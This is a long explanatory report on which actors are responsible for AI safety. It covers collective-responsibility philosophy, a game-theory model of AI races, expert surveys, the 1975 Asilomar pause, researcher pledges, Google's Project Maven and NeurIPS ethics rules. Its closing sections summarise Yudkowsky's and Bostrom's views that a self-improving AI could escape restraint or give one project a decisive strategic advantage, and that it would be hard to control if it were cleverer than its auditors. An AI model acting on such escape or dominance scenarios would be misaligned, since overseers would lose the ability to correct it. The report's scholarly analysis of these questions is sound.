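# Who is responsible for AI safety: researchers, companies, industry or states

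## What it takes for an actor to be responsible for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. People have long disagreed about who should make that effort. Since the 1970s, writers and campaigners have asked researchers to refuse certain work, companies to hold back products, industries to adopt common standards, legislatures to pass laws and governments to sign treaties. The *addressee* of a proposal is the party expected to act on it. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the addressee, and a sound proposal may achieve nothing if it goes to the wrong one.

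The request "labs should pause" can be addressed to different actors. A lab here means a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The request may be meant for a person, such as a chief executive who can cancel a training run or an engineer who can stop working on one. It may be meant for a single company, which would decide through its board and pause while its competitors carried on. It may be meant for several companies together, although they share no board, and antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make certain agreements, may stand in their way. Or it may be meant for a government, since a legislature can order every company in its territory to stop at once. Each reading has a different *unit of agency*, the level at which somebody makes the decision, and the risk of agreeing differs with it. An engineer risks losing a job, a company acting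 alone risks losing its market, and a government acting alone risks seeing the work move abroad.

### Cause, blame and duty

An actor can be called responsible for a harm because it caused the harm, deserves blame for it, or has a duty to prevent the next one. Philosophers call responsibility for past harm backward-looking and the duty to repair or prevent harm forward-looking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Collective Responsibility*, 2005). A different actor can be responsible in each sense. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose because its developer trained it on faulty data. The developer caused the error, but the hospital deserves the blame because its managers had switched off a warning. The duty to prevent a repeat may fall on a regulator that did nothing wrong.

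Calls for someone to take responsibility for advanced AI are mostly forward-looking, because the worst harms they aim to prevent have not happened. This makes it harder to decide who should be responsible. Blame for a past harm goes to whoever caused it, but a duty to prevent future harm could go to whoever caused earlier harm, whoever is best able to stop the next one, or whoever can fairly carry the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open which of these criteria should take priority. It also raises the question, important for AI, of whether anyone has a duty to create an organization that could act if none exists.

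### When a group can hold a duty

Most of the actors asked to take responsibility for AI safety are groups, and philosophers disagree about which groups can have obligations. In 1984, Peter French distinguished an aggregate, "merely a collection of people", from a conglomerate, an organisation that is more than the list of its members. A conglomerate has procedures for choosing a common course of action, enforces standards of conduct on its members, and gives them defined roles and powers. The procedures matter most for AI safety. A *decision procedure* is a settled way for a group to make binding decisions for itself, such as a vote by a board or legislature. A frontier developer has a decision procedure, but "the AI industry" and "the research community" do not.

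Christian List and Philip Pettit consider a group an agent if it has beliefs and goals and can act on the two together. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) adds that such an agent can properly be held responsible only if it can make moral judgments and follow them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls its own choices. A corporation can meet these conditions, but whether it does depends on how its founders and managers have set it up.

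Part of List's reason for not simply holding a group's members responsible is that a group can reach a verdict that none of them shares. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the act took place, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these propositions and accepts the other two, so each would find for the defendant. But every proposition has a majority of two to one. If the court votes on the propositions and derives its verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, and that verdict belongs to the court and its procedure because every judge disagrees with it.

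Some philosophers deny that groups can be responsible. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, and Jan Narveson argued in 2002 that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. The objection is strongest against collective blame, which can fall on members who did nothing wrong. It is much weaker against requests for future action, because somebody who doubts that a company has a mind of its own can still ask its directors to vote for a pause.

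Unorganised groups are a harder case. In 1970 Virginia Held imagined strangers watching an assault that none of them could stop alone but that several could stop together. The strangers have no way of making decisions as a group, but Held considered them responsible for failing to form a group that could act. Hans Bernhard Schmid adds a condition for blaming them, which is that they know what they should be doing together. Stephanie Collins argues that a collection of people without a decision procedure cannot hold a duty, but that each person in it has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could. The extreme case is List's example of a stampede in a town centre, a freak accident in which nobody did anything wrong and the crowd is too unorganised to be responsible for anything.

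As a group, frontier developers are much closer to Held's strangers than to that crowd, because they are few, their leaders can talk to one another, and they can describe the joint action that would help. On either Held's view or Collins's, they should first set up a procedure for pausing together, and then pause.

Inside an organisation, the procedure exists, but so many people contribute to the result that none of them seems answerable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson, who was writing about government, argued for judging each official personally, by whether the official's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether it was voluntary. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible.

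Forty years later, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, described the same confusion in companies that were adopting ethical principles for AI. Engineers may take responsibility for a product's quality but expect managers or legal staff to weigh its social effects. Managers may think their duty is to bring in revenue. The ethicists a company brings in to consider the social effects may be advisers with no real say.

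The 1987 sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a cross-Channel ferry, shows what this can lead to. Almost two hundred people died, and an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but the courts looked for a guilty individual and found nobody whose fault matched the size of the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, and suggests that a powerful organisation in a high-stakes business should get its licence only after showing that its procedures make it fit to bear responsibility. Individuals can still be held responsible as well. Managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorise it and founders who designed the organisation can all share the fault, and List counts regulators among those who authorise.

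### Four questions for an addressee

Many ethicists hold that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. List's requirement of control is a close relative of that principle. It follows that a request needs more than a good reason behind it. It also needs an addressee that can carry it out, and four questions help to find out whether it has one:

1. Can the addressee decide, through a procedure that binds it?
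2. Would its decision change the outcome?
3. Is it legally free to act?
4. Can it bear the cost?

Together, these make up the *ability test*, which the sections below use to compare actors. The test combines the ideas above, but none of the philosophers just named proposed it.

Unorganised groups cannot make decisions as a group. Individuals and single companies can decide, but they tend to be unable to change the outcome, because somebody else can do the work they decline. That inability does not settle whether they are to blame. List observes that when a committee votes by a wide margin, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody is responsible for the result. Asking whether an actor can change the outcome has a more limited use, which is to help a campaigner judge whether that actor alone could deliver what the campaign wants. An actor's legal freedom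 also matters. For a company, it depends on antitrust law and directors' duties to shareholders, and for a state, on the constitution and existing treaties.

Cost is the hardest condition to judge, because an unwilling actor will also claim that it can't afford to act. One workable test is to call a cost unbearable if it would leave the actor unable to keep acting, as bankruptcy would, and merely unwelcome if it would slow growth or lower profits, though many real cases will fall in between.

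An actor that fails any of the four cannot do what is asked of it, while one that passes them all and still does nothing is unwilling. Pressure, persuasion and penalties may move an unwilling actor, but they don't help when the actor is unable. The remedy then is to remove the obstacle or ask someone else. An actor can also be to blame for its own inability. Held's strangers cannot act as a group because they have not organized themselves into one, and a company may be unable to slow down because it signed contracts it could only honour by racing ahead.

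### A race with numbers in it

An actor's inability to hold back is hardest to distinguish from unwillingness in a *collective action problem*, where all would gain from restraint but each has reason not to hold back alone. Companies and governments often describe AI development this way. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace objects to careless talk of what "we" should do and uses simple game theory models to examine whether that description is right.

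In the most useful of them, two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI system or to pass. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the system turns out safe, the builder takes 10 from the other. But with probability *p*, building by either player ends in catastrophe and both lose 10. Grace worked through the case where *p* is 50%. This report uses the same numbers to derive the general version and its ranges.

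If only one player builds, that player loses 1 by building, then gains 10 if all goes well or loses 10 if there is a catastrophe. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the builder's expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. The other player loses 10 either way, to the builder or to the catastrophe. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*.

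| Payoff to a player who... | if the other passes | if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| passes | 0 | −10 |
| builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If the rival passes, building is better than passing when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

When *p* is below 0.45, building is better whatever the other player does. This is a pure collective action problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At a *p* of 0.1, both players build and each expects to lose 2, although both could have had 0. A promise to pass does little to help, because a player who believes it stands to gain 7 by building. The remedy is to change the incentives by penalizing building. A penalty of more than 7 would remove the temptation to build when the other player passes, and one of more than 8 would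 make passing the better choice in every case. Someone with power over both players has to impose the penalty, which for companies usually means a government.

When *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best to copy the other. At Grace's 50%, a player whose rival passes gets 0 by passing and −1 by building, while a player whose rival builds gets −10 by passing and −6 by building. If both players are passing, or both are building, neither gains by switching alone. Passing is the better bet once a player's confidence that the rival will also pass exceeds 0.9/*p* − 1, which is 80% when *p* is 0.5 and 20% when it is 0.75. Inspections could provide that confidence, and so could a *conditional commitment*, a promise that applies only if something else happens, in this case the rival's doing the same.

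Above 0.9, passing is better even for a player who is certain that the other will build. Anyone who builds in this range has misjudged the danger and needs better information. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it.

In practice, each player acts on its own estimate of *p*, and estimates differ. Suppose one company puts the risk at 0.2 and its rival puts it at 0.6. The first will build regardless. The second will then build as well, since an expected loss of 7 is better than a certain loss of 10, though it could truthfully say that it would gladly stop if the first did. One confident player is therefore enough to make a worried one race. The worried player fails the ability test on changing the outcome, because stopping alone would not reduce the danger.

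Grace warns that the numbers are made up, and that the loss from human extinction is not ten times the cost of the research. The thresholds of 0.45 and 0.9 therefore don't apply to the real world, but the division into ranges depends less on the numbers chosen. If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the lower threshold drops to about 0.08. The upper one stays at 0.9, because a player who faces a builder suffers the catastrophe whether or not they build too. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which assurance is the remedy.

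Other simplifications could change the answer. With only one round, nobody can retaliate or build a reputation. With only two players, each needs assurance about only one rival, whereas a company with nine competitors needs it about all nine. The model also assumes the same risk whether one player builds or both do, and players can't spend money on safety. Grace tried a richer version in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half the value of each side's safety work reaches the other. In one setting, the best reply was to put all effort into safety, even though unsafe AI had just a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent was putting all its effort into speed.

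### Whom experts name

Surveys can show whom informed people expect to act. The largest recent one on this question, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

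The experts rated two kinds of actor most responsible. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the same medians on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts thought they and users were the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that such people lack "the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk, which ties responsibility to the ability to act.

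The ratings do not show which of the two leading actors should go first, because the panel in effect rated both "primarily responsible", the top mark on the scale. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a blend of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 5 might mean that an actor ought to act, that it has the means to act, or that it is helping to cause the harm. They acknowledge that they never asked separately who could act, who should, and whose action would be pivotal. The experts were mostly assigning work to other people. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer the study lists, nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government.

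Saeri and colleagues do not expect developers to take responsibility for safety voluntarily. A company that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. They look to governments to correct this through regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. But the same competition gives companies a motive to lobby for weaker rules, so developers and governments could both fail, even though each was meant to make up for the other's failures. Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", an economy-wide version of the problem of many hands, in which so many parties share a responsibility that none of them fulfils it.

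*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, states that national governments "should assume the primary responsibility" for leading and regulating AI safety. It gives companies duties that vary with their place in the supply chain. Developers must design for safety, and firms that deploy AI must review its risks in use. Research institutions are to test systems independently, international organisations to align the rules, and the public to keep watch. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax, so people from the industry helped produce a text that gives the state the leading role. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the work, is also one of the Delphi study's many authors.

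Giving states primary responsibility has clear advantages under the ability test, because a government has a decision procedure and can change the laws that hold companies back. But a state acting alone can have little effect. The World Internet Conference document acknowledges that, because AI crosses borders, measures by individual countries or regions "struggle to impose effective constraints". It proposes a platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly, that could in time bind member states through international conventions. Responsibility would then fall to nearly two hundred governments with no common procedure for deciding to restrain AI, and like Held's strangers, they would have to organise themselves first.

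## Appeals to individual researchers, 1974 to 2021

Scientists have at least once formed a group that could act, as Held asked of the strangers. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments in genetic engineering, and their colleagues did. Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, rather than any particular rule. People who wanted AI researchers to restrain themselves adopted that approach, and in 2017 they also met at Asilomar, but they lacked the conditions that had made it work for the biologists.

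### Why the biologists' pause held

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, called Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing far easier, and biologists at a summer conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

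*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a committee letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until they had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One type gave bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

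On the last morning of the Asilomar meeting, participants voted by a show of hands to resume recombinant DNA work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts only four or five votes against, including one from James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in July 1976.

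Several things helped the pause to hold. Few laboratories did this work, and their leaders knew one another. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose technique had caused much of the alarm. Breaking the pause also offered little reward, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing a full account of it, which would have exposed the violation. The request was also modest. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the committee limited the list of experiments partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it.

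A field's small size was not enough to make an appeal succeed. Time's *Doomsday* dates the last comparable attempt to 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Nuclear physics was also a small field, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt failed.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from scientists who ignored the guidelines. But as Grace points out, nobody enforced the original moratorium, yet compliance was universal. The NIH's control of funding therefore helps to explain why the later guidelines lasted, while the moratorium depended on the opinion of colleagues. Fear of courts and Congress also helped to produce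 the guidelines. On the third evening at Asilomar, a law professor described what courts might do to scientists whose work injured someone, and many participants wanted to regulate themselves before Congress did.

Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that they complied voluntarily. Grace thinks companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety than universities. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) gives more reason to worry about the effect of commerce. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. The pause did not forbid this, but Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety talks. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin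 gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, the team kept working with the resulting clones before eventually destroying them.

Governments filled part of the gap. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler describes how biotechnology companies chose to accommodate regulation there, and the area became one of the industry's main centres.

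Weapons were a much larger gap, because the organisers had kept military uses off the agenda. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) recounts that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to the treaty against biological weapons. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and although scientists could restrain one another, they had no power over a state. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

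The scientists at Asilomar also never faced the hardest test, giving up valuable research permanently, because the feared organisms turned out to pose little danger. There is some reason to doubt that they would have done it, since Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

### Refusal as a matter of conscience

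In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), published the year after Asilomar, the MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to perform some tasks even if they can. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. Weizenbaum argued that some tasks, such as psychotherapy, depend on human respect and understanding, and that others could have irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. The main example of the second kind was speech recognition, which the Pentagon was funding and which Weizenbaum feared would make mass surveillance of telephone calls affordable. Weizenbaum saw no reason to advise students to work on it.

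Weizenbaum alone signed this appeal. He asked only that individual researchers refuse to do the work, which anyone with another way to earn a living could do. The appeal did not stop the work, and in the year the book came out, a team at Carnegie Mellon University completed Harpy, a system that could recognise about a thousand words. Weizenbaum's answer to people who would call refusal pointless was that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself, and that belief in technological inevitability merely soothes the conscience.

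Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could give small groups, or self-replicating machines, the power to cause catastrophe. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy promised to stop writing software if it ever came to seem harmful, but said only that such a day might come.

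A scientist can take an oath alone, but relinquishment works only if nearly everyone capable of the research takes it too. Joy recognised that this would require verification on the scale of arms control. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would push the work underground, where less responsible people would do it. He favoured giving up only narrow, clearly dangerous applications. The two types of experiment that the biologists deferred in 1974 were similarly narrow.

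### What one refusal removes

Many researchers give a simpler reason for carrying on: somebody else would do the work anyway. The philosopher William MacAskill examined this reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). On this view, the effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if the next candidate does.

If a laboratory's first choice for a post would contribute 100 units of progress and the next-best candidate 95, the laboratory loses 5 units when the first choice refuses. Refusal can even speed up the research. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates the idea of working on chemical and biological weapons but knows that his likely replacement would pursue the research with more zeal. If George would contribute 100 units and the replacement 105, George's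 refusal adds 5. Williams meant the example to show that such a calculation leaves out a person's integrity, not that George should take the job. This is close to Weizenbaum's point.

The arithmetic changes when many people refuse together. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who contribute 100 units each, 10,000 in all. Another 60 qualified people outside the laboratory would accept a job there and contribute 95 units each.

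| Researchers who refuse | Replacements hired | Units lost | Share of progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 60 | 60 | 300 | 3% |
| 61 | 60 | 400 | 4% |
| 80 | 60 | 2,300 | 23% |
| 100 | 60 | 4,300 | 43% |

The laboratory loses 5 units for each of the first 60 researchers who refuse. After that it has no replacements left, and it loses the full 100 units for each further refusal. The number of available replacements matters more than any researcher's individual talent. If the 60 outsiders who could serve as replacements also refuse, the laboratory loses 6,000 units instead of 300 when 60 researchers leave. Much of a joint pledge's effect therefore comes from outsiders who would otherwise fill the empty posts.

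The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments covered nearly everyone who could do them, so almost no one was left to take over the work. In AI, many more people could have replaced researchers who stopped. By the late 2010s, the field's two leading conferences alone were accepting papers by thousands of researchers, and companies around the world were hiring them.

The model leaves out some of the influence people have when they refuse to do the work. Replacing them takes time, a few have skills nobody else can supply, and a public resignation may change an employer's or legislator's mind. This last effect is political and does not depend on how much work the person would have done.

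### Letters, principles and one pledge

From 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, tried to gather AI researchers into a group similar to the biologists'. Its open letter that January called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis, who led the AI company DeepMind. Signing involved no commitment, and the immediate practical result was funding from Musk, who gave the institute $10 million. That July the institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 research teams, most of it from his donation.

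Several thousand AI and robotics researchers signed a second letter in July 2015, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Only governments could enact such a ban. The researchers said most of their colleagues had no interest in building these weapons, but they did not pledge to refuse such work themselves.

In January 2017 the institute brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar itself. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, and well over a thousand AI researchers later signed the list. One principle was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that the designers of advanced AI share responsibility for how people use it. A researcher could act on the second alone, but the first required agreement between teams and usually their employers'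 consent. In 1975 an NIH committee had turned the Asilomar statement into rules within a day, but no such body backed the 2017 principles, and researchers could ignore them without losing a grant.

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of July 2018 was different because its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. About 2,400 individuals signed at the launch, along with more than 160 companies and other organisations. DeepMind signed, and so did Hassabis personally. A signatory could keep this promise whatever others did. But most gave up little by signing, since few of them worked on weapons, and armed forces could still hire people who had not signed. The signatories acknowledged this limit by also calling on governments to create strong international norms and laws.

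### Google and Project Maven

The clearest test of researchers' power in these years took place at Google. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The contract became public knowledge in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

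On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had won less than they asked for. Google let the existing contract continue until it expired, and Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

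The protesters made up roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and only a tiny fraction of them resigned. Their leverage came from the backlash, which Greene had described as terrible for the company, according to the news site Gizmodo. Withholding their work should have achieved almost nothing by itself, because they could be replaced. Google also had little to lose by giving way. Internal emails valued the initial contract at about $15 million, with hopes of up to $250 million a year, when Alphabet's annual revenue was above $110 billion. Under the ability test, Google could make the decision, was legally free to make it and could easily afford it.

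The employees changed what Google did, but this did not determine whether the Pentagon got its system. Project Maven continued with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, so Google turned out to be as replaceable as an individual engineer.

The policy they won was a *unilateral commitment*, a promise that does not depend on what others do, and Google could withdraw it. In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, announced the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The revised principles called for human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out weapons. Lifting the ban did not in itself break the personal pledge Hassabis had signed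 in 2018, but a Google engineer who objected to weapons work could no longer point to a company rule.

### How much power researchers have

Many researchers said they would act as the Maven protesters had. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

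These are statements about a hypothetical choice, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. The respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so many may never face the choice. Even if 31 of the 100 researchers in the imaginary laboratory did leave, the effect would depend on the labour market. The laboratory would lose about 1.6% of its progress if 60 replacements were available, but 21.5% if only 10 were.

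Zhang and colleagues also asked whom researchers would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, averaging above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The survey team noted that the bodies researchers trusted most had little part in developing or managing AI. The survey also found that 68% of respondents thought the field should give safety higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a figure of about 70% from a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023.

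*Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) makes the optimistic case that technology workers are "a scarce and valuable asset" and therefore have power. David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues tested that idea in *It's about power* (2023). They surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21, across five continents and many kinds of organisation. The participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military work and whether their industry should exist at all. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Insecure personal circumstances made it risky to object, and employers' incentives discouraged it. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, and that engineers need help to build collective power.

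Specialists in ethics face similar obstacles. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and measurable targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took considerable personal risks. Both studies rest on interviews or small samples of volunteers, so they can explain how people are held back but not what proportion of the workforce is affected.

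### Putting the duty into the publication process

Unlike a scattered profession, a conference can set conditions that every author must meet. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Ethics advisers examined papers that reviewers had flagged, and Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of authors from NeurIPS and one other conference, 59% had already agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it.

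In 2021, after one year, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered reproducibility as well as ethics. In one item, authors stated whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The conference kept its ethics reviewers and added ethical guidelines. Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine and colleagues collected the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

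Even a stricter conference rule would have come late, because researchers have usually done the work by the time they submit a paper. Rejecting the paper does not undo the work. Companies could also release models without going through a conference. In 2019 OpenAI decided on its own first to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a text generator it thought people might misuse, and then to release it that November.

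## Duties of whoever builds advanced AI first, 2000 to 2022

OpenAI could decide alone what to do with GPT-2 because, for several months, nobody else had a comparable model to release. An influential group of writers expected advanced AI as a whole to develop this way, with one project reaching it so far ahead of the others that its choices would settle the outcome for everyone. If they were right, the people to persuade were those who would get there first, and persuading a whole profession or legislature mattered little.

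### The programming team

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how a programming team might build a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people without harming them. He expected AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, possibly very fast, and advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The programmers therefore had to get its goals right beforehand, because an owner or regulator who noticed a mistake afterwards would be too late to correct it.

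Yudkowsky considered asking legislators instead and rejected the idea. He argued that a law can only require what a court can check, and compared a Friendliness law to one ordering programmers to write well-structured code. Programmers who don't understand the concept would write code that only looks well structured. He also argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, and that it would impose its mistakes on all the better projects too.

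He also rejected Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, published the year before. He wrote that Joy's "we" assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". Even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper, and the technology would come within reach of a defiant state, then a faction, and eventually a lone hacker.

That left what Yudkowsky called selective support, which meant speeding up the technology you wanted to come first. For him that was Friendly AI, which his institute both worked on and urged other projects to adopt. The strategy was attractive because every supporter added something, whereas a ban does nothing until its backers have enough political power to pass it.

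The plan depended on safety adding little work. Yudkowsky guessed that a team would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careless rival would gain little speed. He also trusted that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects and be the most likely to handle the problem well. But he saw that abundant computing power could undermine both assumptions, because brute-force methods would then compete with insight and safety would take up a larger share of the work. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that case, but not a hundred. Developers now train their systems with enormous amounts of computing power, which is closer to the case he feared.

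Yudkowsky did not think outsiders could make a careless project safe at the last minute. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that the successful project did not have to be MIRI's, but that its builders would need great concern for safety from the start. He saw nothing close to that level of concern in the AI projects of the time.

### The leading project and its sponsor

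The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the single-project view in *Superintelligence* (2014). The leading project might gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the world. It could then stop every other project, so only its own safety would matter.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and the rival can still compete. If capability doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. Bostrom thought such rapid growth was likely once machines could do most of the work of improving themselves, though he argued that the leader might gain a decisive advantage even without it.

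Yudkowsky addressed a team of programmers, while Bostrom addressed a larger project that would need a rich sponsor, such as a company or a government. John Danaher, in a summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explains that Bostrom saw two problems of control. The sponsor has to make sure that the developers do what it wants, and the project has to make sure that the AI does. Ordinary management tools, such as audits and incentives, can help with the developers but are much less help with a system that is cleverer than the auditors. Bostrom also proposed that anyone building superintelligence should build it for the benefit of all humanity, a principle that a project could adopt without waiting for its rivals.

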